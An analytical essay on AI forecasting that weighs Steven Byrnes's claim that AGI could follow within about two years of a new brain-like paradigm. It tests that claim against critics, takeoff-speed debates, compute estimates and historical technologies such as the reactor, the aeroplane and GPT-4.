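If researchers find the last missing idea in 2033, AGI arrives by 2035 only if they can build it in about two years. Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who expects the next paradigm in 5 to 25 years, makes the most detailed argument that they could. Byrnes (2025) estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that once a new kind of AI is clearly relevant to AGI, turning it into superintelligence will take zero to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. AGI would presumably come before superintelligence, so it would take no longer than that.

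Byrnes offers these numbers as guesses, and few people who work on AI safety agree with them. But they follow from a chain of specific claims that readers can check one at a time.

### How Byrnes arrives at a short window

Byrnes assumes that LLMs will never reach AGI, however far developers extend them, and acknowledges that he doesn't argue for this. His case therefore applies only if AGI comes from a new insight, and a reader who expects current methods to be enough can accept it without changing their forecast.

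He thinks a fairly simple general learning algorithm exists but has yet to be discovered, and his evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks it starts out more or less random and learns almost everything it knows. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change them after humans split from chimpanzees. Yet this one design let humans invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which helped anyone survive on the savannah. Nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of theories about what its layers do, and none has led to a useful program.

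A general learner of this kind would not need a separate development project for each job. A person operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. Most forecasters expect that adapting AI to each new field will take a lot of work, done at first by people and later by AI. Byrnes expects this work to be unnecessary.

Byrnes also thinks such a system would seem useless for most of its development. LLMs acquire human knowledge quickly because they imitate human text, but he thinks imitation doesn't help much in going beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as children do. Children who grow up without a grammatical language to copy invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. An LLM trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. He compares the new system to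 AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but going far beyond that takes little extra work. He argues that anything that could keep a brain-like system from superintelligence would already have kept it from using language or doing research that LLMs can't do.

Slow progress after that point would require a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove. Developers can easily add speed, copies and bigger networks, so the bottleneck would have to be something else that lets the system do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of anything that fits. If researchers get stuck on a detail, they can consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which should be much easier to interpret once someone understands in outline how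 the brain learns.

Finally, he expects training to need so little computing power that nobody will have to wait for data centres or investors. In the extreme case, a single training run could take a system from irrelevant to superintelligent within a week.

### When the clock starts

The length of the development window depends heavily on which event marks its start. At least three choices are reasonable: when someone writes down the right idea, when a toy system shows that the idea does something, and when a system built on the idea is clearly relevant to AGI.

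| Starting point | What exists at that point | Time left, according to Byrnes | The same clock for LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea on paper | A paper that few people read | Much more than seven years from the first paper | Nine years since the transformer paper (2017), and no AGI yet |
| Toy demonstration | Small models that win a few benchmarks | Even odds of seven years or less, as a starting guess | Eight years since the first GPT (2018) |
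| Plainly relevant system | AI that does important work LLMs can't do, or that many people expect to become AGI soon | Zero to two years, to superintelligence | Four years since ChatGPT (2022) |

The first two of Byrnes's figures come from an argument with Yarrow Bouchard. Bouchard (2025) wrote in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* that even if someone discovered the right new paradigm soon, it was extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI within seven years. Byrnes replied that nobody in 2018 would have believed what LLMs could do by 2025. But he agreed that getting from the *first* obscure paper to AGI takes much longer than seven years. His claim was about the time after the *last* obscure paper, when the approach becomes too impressive to ignore. He added that someone may have published the right idea ten years ago without anyone noticing, because it doesn't do anything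 impressive yet.

The two of them therefore disagree less than their numbers suggest. The same is true of Yann LeCun, who published a roadmap to human-level AI in 2022 and said in 2024 that reaching it would take at least another decade and probably much longer. That is at least twelve years after his paper, but he could still believe that AGI will take only two years to build once the core problems are understood.

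The understanding date, as defined here, falls between the toy demonstration and the plainly relevant system. An untested idea isn't enough, because researchers can't yet tell it from the many ideas that don't work. But they could know how to solve every core problem before they have a plainly relevant system. Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years leaves out any time between gaining that knowledge and having such a system, so it understates the window.

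This can cause a serious mistake in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects the key paper in 2031, adds Byrnes's two years and gets AGI in 2033. If the idea first spends five years in toy models, the system becomes relevant only in 2036, and AGI misses the deadline even though Byrnes was right about the final stretch. (These dates are illustrative.)

Byrnes's short development window is also compatible with AGI arriving late. Counted from June 2025, his range of 5 to 25 years runs from 2030 to 2050. If the probability were spread evenly over that range, just over a quarter of it would fall before the end of 2035. He doubts that anyone will build AGI in under five years but doesn't rule it out.

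He expects the decisive algorithm to remain a niche method with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses, as probabilistic programming is today, until perhaps two years before superintelligence. If he is right, a forecaster who sees no sign of a new paradigm at the end of 2033 still couldn't rule out AGI by 2035.

### Whether the cortex holds a missing algorithm

The brain proves that a general learner can exist, but not that current AI lacks the learning algorithm. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one critic quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same critic notes that several network designs quite unlike the transformer perform about as well as it does, which suggests that the gains come from scale and not from a special design. Another commenter replied that these designs might all share the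 same flaw. Someone who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suspected that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that LLMs lack an equivalent of the parts underneath. In that case, developers could build AGI by adding to the LLMs they already have.

It is also unclear how simple the algorithm is. One commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each one useful, so the brain probably combines many separate innovations. The genome has room for 20 of them. Researchers might find a few, build something clearly on the way to AGI but hugely expensive or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and then need years to find the rest.

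Byrnes replied that a brain-like system with parts missing would not be impressive, because it would do nothing that LLMs can't. Another commenter supported him with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers might likewise copy the brain's tricks in a different order from the one in which evolution found them.

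This is a good reply, but it only shows that a sudden result is possible. People with brain injuries often lose one ability and keep most of the others, so it seems at least as likely that a partial copy would do some things well. Researchers would then notice it early, so the window would start sooner and last longer than two years.

The 100,000 neuroscience papers help only if the missing idea resembles the brain. Ryan Greenblatt, a forecaster at Redwood Research who wrote the longest reply to Byrnes, doesn't think brain-like AGI is the most likely outcome even if LLMs fail. He also doubts that an outline of how the brain works would let researchers work out the rest quickly. The papers describe the brain in great detail, but neuroscientists wrote them without knowing which details mattered for learning, and may not have recorded the right ones.

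### Sudden or gradual progress

The argument about whether AI will arrive suddenly is much older than LLMs. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the first research institute on AI risk, debated it at length on a blog. Yudkowsky thought that a small team could build a machine that improved itself from unimpressive to overwhelming within weeks or even days. Hanson thought that intelligence consists of many parts, which many organisations would improve gradually, so no single project would get far ahead. Byrnes largely sides with Yudkowsky but doesn't rely on self-improvement, because he argues that an AI that is excellent at AI research already has the general ability that mattered.

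Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the best-known case for the gradual view, argues that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. So if many people are trying to build AGI, someone will build a slightly worse version first, and that version would already transform the economy. He counts progress as gradual if the world economy doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in one. Even in this "slow" scenario, a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times today's rate.

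Gradual progress could still reach AGI early. Christiano, who expects gradual progress, now thinks AI might surpass humans within 18 months, while Byrnes, who expects a sudden jump, thinks it could take until 2050. Useful systems would arrive earlier under gradual progress than under a sudden jump, and in this respect the gradual view is more optimistic about the next few years.

In a 2021 debate that the two published, Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay almost line by line. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, one of his points is that progress often looks smooth only afterwards, when people know which measurement to plot. The warning is fair, but a forecaster can partly avoid the problem by choosing the measurement in advance. METR did so, and its chart has kept rising fairly steadily.

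The two sides also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Humans became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years, which is fast compared with earlier evolution, and one side argues that AI might make a similar leap. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas developers select AI for usefulness at every stage. Ngo examined this exchange closely in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and the comparison is too loose to justify a larger shift.

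Events since then are some evidence for the gradual view. In his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt points out that heavy investment in AI has come before AGI, as people who expected gradual progress predicted and people who expected a sudden jump mostly didn't. He thinks this should shift the odds by about two to one in favor of the gradual view, so someone who thought the two views equally likely would now give the sudden view one chance in three. The shift is modest because the investment went into LLMs. If Byrnes is right that LLMs are a dead end, that investment is little evidence about what comes after them.

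Greenblatt's main objection is that nobody would develop the new approach in isolation. Early, weak versions would probably work best combined with LLMs, and developers could train them on human text even though the brain learns without that much imitation. AI progress would then roughly follow the existing trend. Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. When a clever person hears a claim she doesn't understand, she asks what it means. He thinks a module that made her repeat the claim in similar situations would get in the way of her learning.

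But developers could give the new algorithm an LLM as a tool, or use an LLM to prepare its training material, without building imitation into the algorithm itself. People learn a great deal from books without parroting them, and a new kind of AI could presumably do the same. Greenblatt seems right that companies would try every combination they could think of, since each would bring in revenue sooner. Byrnes's best defence is that the researchers developing the algorithm may not work for those companies.

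### What language models needed after their core idea

LLMs are the obvious test of whether a simple core leads to a short development window. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could explain most of what matters in a modern LLM, yet modern LLMs took many years of research to develop, even after the core was known.

Byrnes addresses this objection in a separate essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and in July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* that points to it. He argues that the core learning algorithm has improved surprisingly little. Apart from the transformer itself and one correction to how developers size their models, he thinks better algorithms have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The usual estimate is threefold a year, which would compound to several thousandfold over the same period.

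Byrnes attributes most of the other gains to things that a brain-like system wouldn't need. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, for example, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of six from cheaper hardware, eight from better training data, five from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware. A system that doesn't learn from a huge collection of text wouldn't need the better data, and one that trains on a few chips wouldn't need years of work on making thousands of chips run together.

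Byrnes notes that he has never trained an LLM, and he doesn't consider the comparison strong evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that he leaves out the most important advances. Byrnes puts reinforcement learning in a separate category because he doesn't consider it really a gain in efficiency. But it can count as one, since a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it. It also made advanced mathematics and long programming tasks possible.

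The commenter's point matters more for the development window than the efficiency figures do, because an approach can be close to its maximum efficiency and still need several new ideas to reach AGI. ChatGPT was clearly relevant to AGI in 2022, but it mainly lacked abilities rather than a cheaper way to train. The ability to reason through long problems arrived two years later, and ChatGPT still can't learn continually.

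Byrnes could answer that LLMs became relevant early only because they imitate people, so they had more left to learn afterwards. This is consistent, but it means the LLM record is not evidence for or against his view. His short window then depends almost entirely on the claim that a system that doesn't imitate people will become impressive only when it is nearly finished. His main example is AlphaZero, but a program can score a game of Go instantly, and running a company provides no such immediate, automatic score.

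### Thirty person-years or millions

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures team's scenario, also has AI going from impressive to superintelligent within months. But according to Byrnes, this stretch takes millions of person-years of research in the scenario, at least 30,000 times his own upper estimate of 30 person-years. OpenAI had 3,000 employees in early 2025, who could in principle do 30 person-years of work in four days but would need more than 300 years to do a million.

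The two forecasts reach similar speeds in opposite ways. Byrnes explains this with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance rises, but AI does so much of the research that effort grows faster. Byrnes instead expects recalcitrance to drop sharply when the paradigm changes, so ordinary human effort is enough for rapid progress. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up research much can therefore still expect a short window, though AI help with research would shorten it further.

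Person-years are a poor guide to calendar time, however, because some work can't happen in parallel. Suppose 15 of the brain's 20 innovations remain when a system first looks relevant, and each takes four months to find. If researchers can work on three at a time, they finish in 20 months. If each innovation depends on the one before it, they need five years, and hiring more people won't help. These numbers are invented, but the number of steps that must happen in sequence probably matters more than the total amount of work.

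Byrnes's challenge to name the bottleneck is harder to answer. Greenblatt suggests computing efficiency, since the first versions of a new approach might need 1,000 times as much computing power as the brain to match top experts, and reducing that would take a long time. Testing continual learning could be another bottleneck. Researchers may have to run a system in a job for about six months to find out whether it still learns well after that long. If the first four designs fail, those tests alone would take two years, unless simulations can replace them.

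### How much computing power AGI would need

One of the main ways Byrnes differs from other forecasters is in how much computing power he thinks AGI needs. He expects that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and could also train one from scratch. He thinks training would take about a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 calculations compared with about 2 × 10^25.

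Byrnes bases this on how much computation the brain does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming card from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI. He treats 10^14 calculations a second as a generous upper limit for the brain. If the brain runs at that rate, it does about 6 × 10^22 calculations over 20 years of growing up, which is roughly his training figure.

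Others are much less certain about the brain's computing power. Joe Carlsmith, in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 calculations a second, but that is ten million times what the gaming card can do. He also stresses that training such a system is a substantial challenge beyond having a computer that could run it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objected that graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's signals are sparse. A card whose top speed matches the brain's could therefore be much slower in practice.

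Byrnes's 75% estimate also assumes that people have already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. If those years came after the system was clearly relevant, development would exceed his two-year limit. He expects them to come while the system still looks unimportant, because nobody would wait through a year-long training run when a few months of work could make it much shorter. But a niche project has few people to do that work, and when an approach suddenly looks promising, a company with a large data centre will probably run the inefficient version at once. Greenblatt likewise thinks that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

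How long the training runs take depends on which estimate is right. Byrnes expects them to last a couple of weeks on about ten H100s, a common data-centre chip. Ten H100s do about 10^16 calculations a second at full speed, so 2 × 10^22 calculations would take about three weeks, or between six and seven at half speed. That is close enough to his estimate, and researchers could make dozens of attempts.

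Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* discusses a less favourable case, a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 calculations and assumes that computers will be roughly 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. Training would then take 10^27 calculations, or about 3,000 years on ten H100s. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could do it in under eight months. If developers needed five full attempts in sequence, training alone would take more than three years. So Byrnes could be wrong about computing power by a factor of 50,000 and AGI would still be affordable, but his two-year window would probably be too short.

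Greenblatt also estimates, based on how AlphaGo Zero improved at Go, that going from a skilled human to far beyond the best one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. This is a good argument against a sudden superintelligence, but a weaker one against a short wait for AGI, which only has to match skilled humans, the starting point of his estimate.

### Who expects a short window

Scott Alexander also expects a short window, but for a different reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he notes that developers took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT and spent most of that time scaling up. They have now done that scaling, so if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company that believes in it can quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

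Alexander's argument is simpler than Byrnes's and in some ways better, because the data centres already exist. But ChatGPT wasn't AGI, so the five years that Alexander wants to shorten cover only part of the development of AGI. A company also has to believe in the new idea before pursuing it, and Alexander himself says that the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. He expects them to try the proposals they already have once progress stalls, and to find a working one within a few months, which assumes that the right proposal is already among them.

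Greenblatt expects slightly slower progress than either of them. He thinks the rise to superintelligence will take between six months and a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance that it takes about a decade. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance of a less extreme but still sudden jump, worth at least two years of normal progress, before AI can fully automate AI research.

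He also gives a rare estimate of how AGI would come about if it arrived before 2035. He thinks it is about 65% likely that LLMs would have essentially scaled to AGI or to full automation of AI research, which leaves roughly a third for everything else, including Byrnes's new-insight scenario. Another comment puts the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if LLM progress stalls, partly because experiments on the scale of a human lifetime of learning now cost only about $200,000.

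Later events have weakened one part of Byrnes's argument. He wrote in 2025 that LLMs would remain ordinary research tools, like Google or a programming library, and would not find the new paradigm themselves. He also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that may have a short, elegant solution and still resist everyone. Claude has since helped Levent Alpöge produce his proof of it, which has so far passed the main checks. A tool that can do that might well help find a learning algorithm, which would bring forward the date when the core problems are understood and also shorten the development window that follows.

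Where the window falls within Byrnes's range makes little difference to a 2035 forecast. In the earlier illustration, the missing idea has a median wait of ten years. The chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is then 46% if building it takes no time once the idea arrives, and 38% if it takes two years. But if it takes seven years, which Bouchard would consider optimistic, the idea has to arrive by the end of 2028 and the chance falls to 13%.

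## Testing the short window against past technologies

Byrnes's argument for a window of two years or less is theoretical, and one way to check it is to see how long similar projects took. Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class. They decide which cases belong in the class, measure how long each one took, use the results as a first estimate for the new project, and then adjust for how the new project differs.

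The rule for choosing cases should come before the cases themselves, because people tend to pick examples that suit them. Someone who expects a short window thinks of the atomic bomb, and a sceptic thinks of fusion power. A fair rule would include any technology whose central principle had been shown to work on a small scale before a funded group set out to build a particular larger system from it. Unfinished projects have to count too, as do the barriers that AI has yet to overcome.

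### Seven cases

Each case below has two possible starting dates, the date of the small-scale demonstration and the date when researchers had the last idea they needed. The second corresponds to the understanding date. The bracketed numbers are the years from each date to a working system.

| Technology | Small-scale demonstration | Last missing idea | Working system | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
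| Program that masters board games from the rules alone | AlphaGo, January 2016 (1.9) | Learning without human games, by April 2017 (0.7) | AlphaZero, December 2017 | Simplifying the method and extending it to other games |
| Nuclear reactor | Fission, December 1938 (4.0) | Graphite in place of water, July 1939 (3.4) | December 1942 | Raising money, and making pure graphite and uranium |
| GPT-4 | Transformer, June 2017 (5.8) | Training a language model on human ratings, September 2020 (2.5) | March 2023 | Data centres, text, staff and testing |
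| Aeroplane | Lilienthal's glides, 1891 (12) | Reliable data on wings, December 1901 (2.0) | December 1903 | Building gliders, an engine and propellers |
| Transatlantic telegraph | Cable under the English Channel, 1851 (15) | A cable that worked for a month, August 1858 (8) | July 1866 | Raising money and replacing lost cable |
| Neural network that wins at image recognition | Backpropagation, 1986 (26) | 1986 or about 2010 (26 or 2) | 2012 | Waiting for labelled photographs and fast chips |
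| Fusion power plant | Controlled fusion in a hot gas, 1958 (68 so far) | Unknown | None yet | Controlling the gas and building ever larger machines |

The seven technologies took a median of 12 years from the demonstration, and only AlphaZero took less than two. They took a median of 2.5 to 3.4 years from the last missing idea, and two or three of them took two years or less. So a two-year window is somewhat short but has precedent, if it is counted from the last missing idea.

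The median is uncertain because the understanding date for neural networks could be 1986 or around 2010. Backpropagation works out how much each parameter contributed to an error, and in 1986 researchers showed that it could train networks with several layers. In 2012 a network called AlexNet used it to win the ImageNet image-recognition contest, after training for about six days on two gaming cards with 1.2 million labelled photographs. Neither the cards nor the photographs existed in 1986. AlexNet also used newer tricks, such as a simpler response function for its artificial neurons, which researchers had begun to adopt around 2010. The window was two years if those tricks were essential, or 26 years if data and computing power would have been enough without them. Experts could still disagree about this today, so they probably won't recognise the understanding date for AGI when it comes.

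AlphaZero is a generous test of the short window because AlphaGo could already beat professionals. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt points out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill, and counting from 2016 leaves those years out. The count for the reactor could also start earlier. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* from If Anyone Builds It, and counting from then would make the gap nine years.

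### From the transformer to GPT-4

GPT-4 is the closest precedent for AGI because it came out of the same industry. In June 2017, eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer as a better way to translate text. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. A year later, OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the text of about 7,000 books and then adapted it to other tasks. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with about 13 times as many parameters, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with over 100 times as many as GPT-2. By then OpenAI had found that performance improved predictably with scale, which made it easier to justify spending far more.

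In September 2020, OpenAI showed that a language model trained on people's ratings could write summaries that readers preferred to human-written ones. As far as outsiders know, GPT-4 needed no further big idea, but OpenAI took another two and a half years to release it. The company had to gather data, hire people to write and rate answers, and get access to a much larger computing cluster. GPT-4's training used nearly a million times as much computation as the 2017 translation model. OpenAI finished the main training in August 2022, then tested and adjusted the model for about seven months before release.

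Byrnes says LLMs didn't exist in 2018, and he counts five years from then to GPT-4 in 2023. Like Scott Alexander, he expects a new paradigm to develop faster because the data centres already exist, and he adds that so do the trained staff.

This would save time, but probably not enough to bring the whole process under two years. GPT-4 came 69 months after the transformer, and 50 of those months lie between the first GPT and the end of GPT-4's training. Suppose ready-made data centres and staff had halved those 50 months. The first year of exploration and the final seven months of testing would remain, for a total of 44 months, or almost four years. (The halving is a guess.)

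If the goal is AGI rather than GPT-4, this case is still unfinished, like fusion. Anyone who uses the 5.8 years as an estimate for AGI assumes that the next key idea will be enough to reach it, although the transformer wasn't.

### What made some gaps short

The quickest projects had most of their equipment, materials, data and money before anyone had the last idea they needed. DeepMind could use thousands of Google's AI chips for AlphaZero, which generated its training data by playing against itself. The Wright brothers paid for wood, cloth and a small engine with the profits of their bicycle shop.

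The reactor had no such head start. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes borrowing $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for his first experiment on uranium. In July 1939 he asked the Navy for money, and the Navy replied that it had almost no way to support such research. Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt on 2 August, but Szilard heard nothing until October. Columbia University got a $40,000 contract for the work in autumn 1940. The reactor then needed over 300 tonnes of very pure graphite. The bomb needed factories to produce its fuel, so it wasn't ready until July 1945.

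AGI development is much better supplied with money and chips, even if growth in computing power slows after 2028. The supply of data is less certain. A system that learns on the job may need long records of how people do their work, including what they tried and what went wrong, and few companies keep these.

How fast a team can repeat a trial also matters. With gliders, the Wrights had tested roughly one new design a year. They then built a wind tunnel and tested 38 model wings, each at 45 angles, in about three weeks, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*. An attempt to lay an Atlantic cable, by contrast, required a ship and an entire new cable. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) recounts that one crew lost the end of the cable at sea after laying over a thousand miles of it, and that the next attempt had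 to wait about a year and needed a new company. She attributes most of the rest of the eight-year delay to a lack of support.

AI researchers can try a new learning algorithm on a small model within hours, but a test of continual learning on the job might take six months. The window could be short if small experiments predict what large systems will do, as they largely did for pretraining. Otherwise, progress could be closer to the pace of the Atlantic cable.

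The third condition is whether one working example is enough. It was for AlphaZero, because DeepMind only had to train one program that won. The Wrights proved that people could fly by staying up for 59 seconds, but they didn't build an aeroplane that could turn and stay up for half an hour until October 1905, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. Fusion is harder still. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of fusion fuel than its lasers delivered to it, but a power plant has to do this many times a second for years and sell the electricity at a price people will pay.

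Developers would need to train only one AGI, since they can copy software almost for free. But that system would have to do almost all cognitive work, and a brilliant result in one field doesn't show that it can. AGI looks more like AlphaZero or GPT-4 than like fusion, mainly because the money and equipment already exist. If this comparison fails, the most likely reason is that tests are slow.

### How often technologies jump

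If AGI followed quickly from one idea, AI's abilities would probably jump well above their previous trend. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in past technologies, using records such as the tallest building and the fastest Atlantic crossing. Its researchers extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record represented. Grace, who led the work, called a jump "large" if it represented more than 100 years of that progress, and "robust" if she judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

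The study covered 37 or 38 trends (Grace gives both numbers). Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and another five caused robust jumps worth 10 to 100 years. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, or about 1% over the nine years to 2035.

That rate could be too high or too low. AI Impacts (2015) describes it as a loose upper bound because the group deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Discover reports that the group offered between $50 and $500 for good examples. But most of the jumps happened after 1800, while some of the trends go back thousands of years, so the average may be too low for modern technology.

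Neither of the study's two AI trends had a robust jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier ImageNet results, although the contest was too new to have much of a trend.

A jump in performance can also follow a long development window. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. This is one of the clearest jumps in the study, yet building the bomb took six and a half years from the discovery of fission and cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

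Other jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, flying about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Grace thinks an observer who followed rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump that came when the first intercontinental missile flew in 1957. AGI could arrive the same way if AI's reliability improves steadily until long projects suddenly become feasible. People who tracked reliability would have some warning.

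Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. They show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time. But few people were trying to improve suitcases, whereas AI companies spend billions looking for better methods.

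One finding in the study favours a short window. The rate of progress changed sharply in fifteen of the trends, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are an example. Theory seemed to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected ceramic that reached that limit, a related one passed 90 degrees the next year, and by 1988 the record was about 125. Grace calls the link between jumps and faster growth a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a surprising result from a new kind of AI should make a forecaster expect more such results soon.

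### What Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi really doubted

People who think AGI could be close without anyone realising it often tell two stories, both of which appear in Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

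The evidence for Wright's forecast is his own memory. He mentioned it in a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, according to Great Aviation Quotes. In another account, he remembered predicting that people would fly, but not in his lifetime. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* describes how Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, raises the possibility, among others, that Wright was expressing frustration and not making a real forecast.

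Wright had good reason to be frustrated. He and his brother were on their way home from a summer in which their new glider had produced far too little lift. That autumn they used their wind tunnel to find out why. They had suspected the wing tables of Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pilot, but by mid-December they knew the tables were largely correct. The main error was in a number for air pressure that engineers had trusted for almost 150 years. Wright made his gloomy prediction a few months before he had the data he needed, and once he had it, he flew within about two years.

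Fermi's doubt was also about the result of an experiment that nobody had done yet. Szilard recalls that in early 1939 Fermi called it a "remote possibility" that uranium released neutrons when it split, which might allow a chain reaction. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if it means "we may die of it". On 3 March, Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn did the experiment in one afternoon and saw the neutrons. Fermi also detected them in a separate experiment. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* reports that about two neutrons were released for each one absorbed.

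Fermi's estimate was thus out of date within weeks, and the reactor that Anderson, another Columbia physicist, helped build first ran almost four years later. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single case can't show that the estimate was bad. One commenter on *Failures in technology forecasting?* replies that Fermi still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, which shows how much information he lacked. This is fair, though most of that missing information was the result of one experiment.

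Szilard's doubts are better evidence than either story because he put them in writing at the time. He had spent years looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the idea because he couldn't make it work. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium splits. Szilard heard the news in January and sent a telegram on the 26th to cancel his letter.

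Even the people closest to a problem can therefore give up just before someone finds the missing piece, so pessimism among AI researchers is weak evidence that the understanding date is far away. But optimism can be just as wrong. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recall high hopes between 1885 and 1900 that the age of flying would soon begin. Then Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, and Lilienthal and another glider pilot died in crashes. People who want to show that experts are too cautious rarely mention those hopes. *Failures in technology forecasting?* also points out this selection problem, since someone looking for four bad forecasts could find them almost as easily if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time.

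After the decisive measurements, the Wrights needed two more years and Fermi nearly four, so neither story is evidence of a window shorter than two years.

### A range for the window

A defensible estimate is that AGI will arrive one to eight years after the core problems are understood, with a median of about three years. There is perhaps a one in three chance that it takes two years or less, and a one in four chance that the window falls outside the one-to-eight-year range. These figures are a judgement based on seven hand-picked cases, not a statistical result.

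The median development time depends on how good the first working system has to be. If the aeroplane's development is measured to the practical machine of 1905, and the reactor's to the bomb, the median rises from about three years to between four and six. These later endpoints are probably a better comparison for AGI, which has to be reliable enough to do skilled work. But AI companies already have the money and equipment that the early physicists lacked, which brings the estimate back towards three years.

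Several biases make the range too short. Six of the seven projects succeeded, and technologies that failed are harder to remember. A forecaster could reduce this bias by drawing cases at random from an old list of expected inventions, such as the RAND Corporation's 1964 survey of experts. Hindsight also makes the last missing idea easy to identify. Researchers at the time often wrongly thought they had everything they needed, as happened with fusion. Most of the seven systems had to do one fairly narrow task, whereas AGI has to do almost everything that skilled people do at a desk.

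The range may be too long because the researchers in these cases did nearly all the thinking themselves. AI that can do a large part of the research could shorten even a window with many slow, difficult steps, except where the work has to wait for a factory or a six-month test.

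## Estimating how far AI speeds up its own development

AI could also shorten the wait for AGI by doing AI research. Better AI gets more research done, the research produces better AI, and each round may take less time than the last. AI companies call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. Unlike the simple algorithm Byrnes has in mind, the loop could sharply accelerate progress even if the remaining problems keep getting harder, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. It could also start without a new paradigm, since LLMs already write code and run experiments at the companies that build them.

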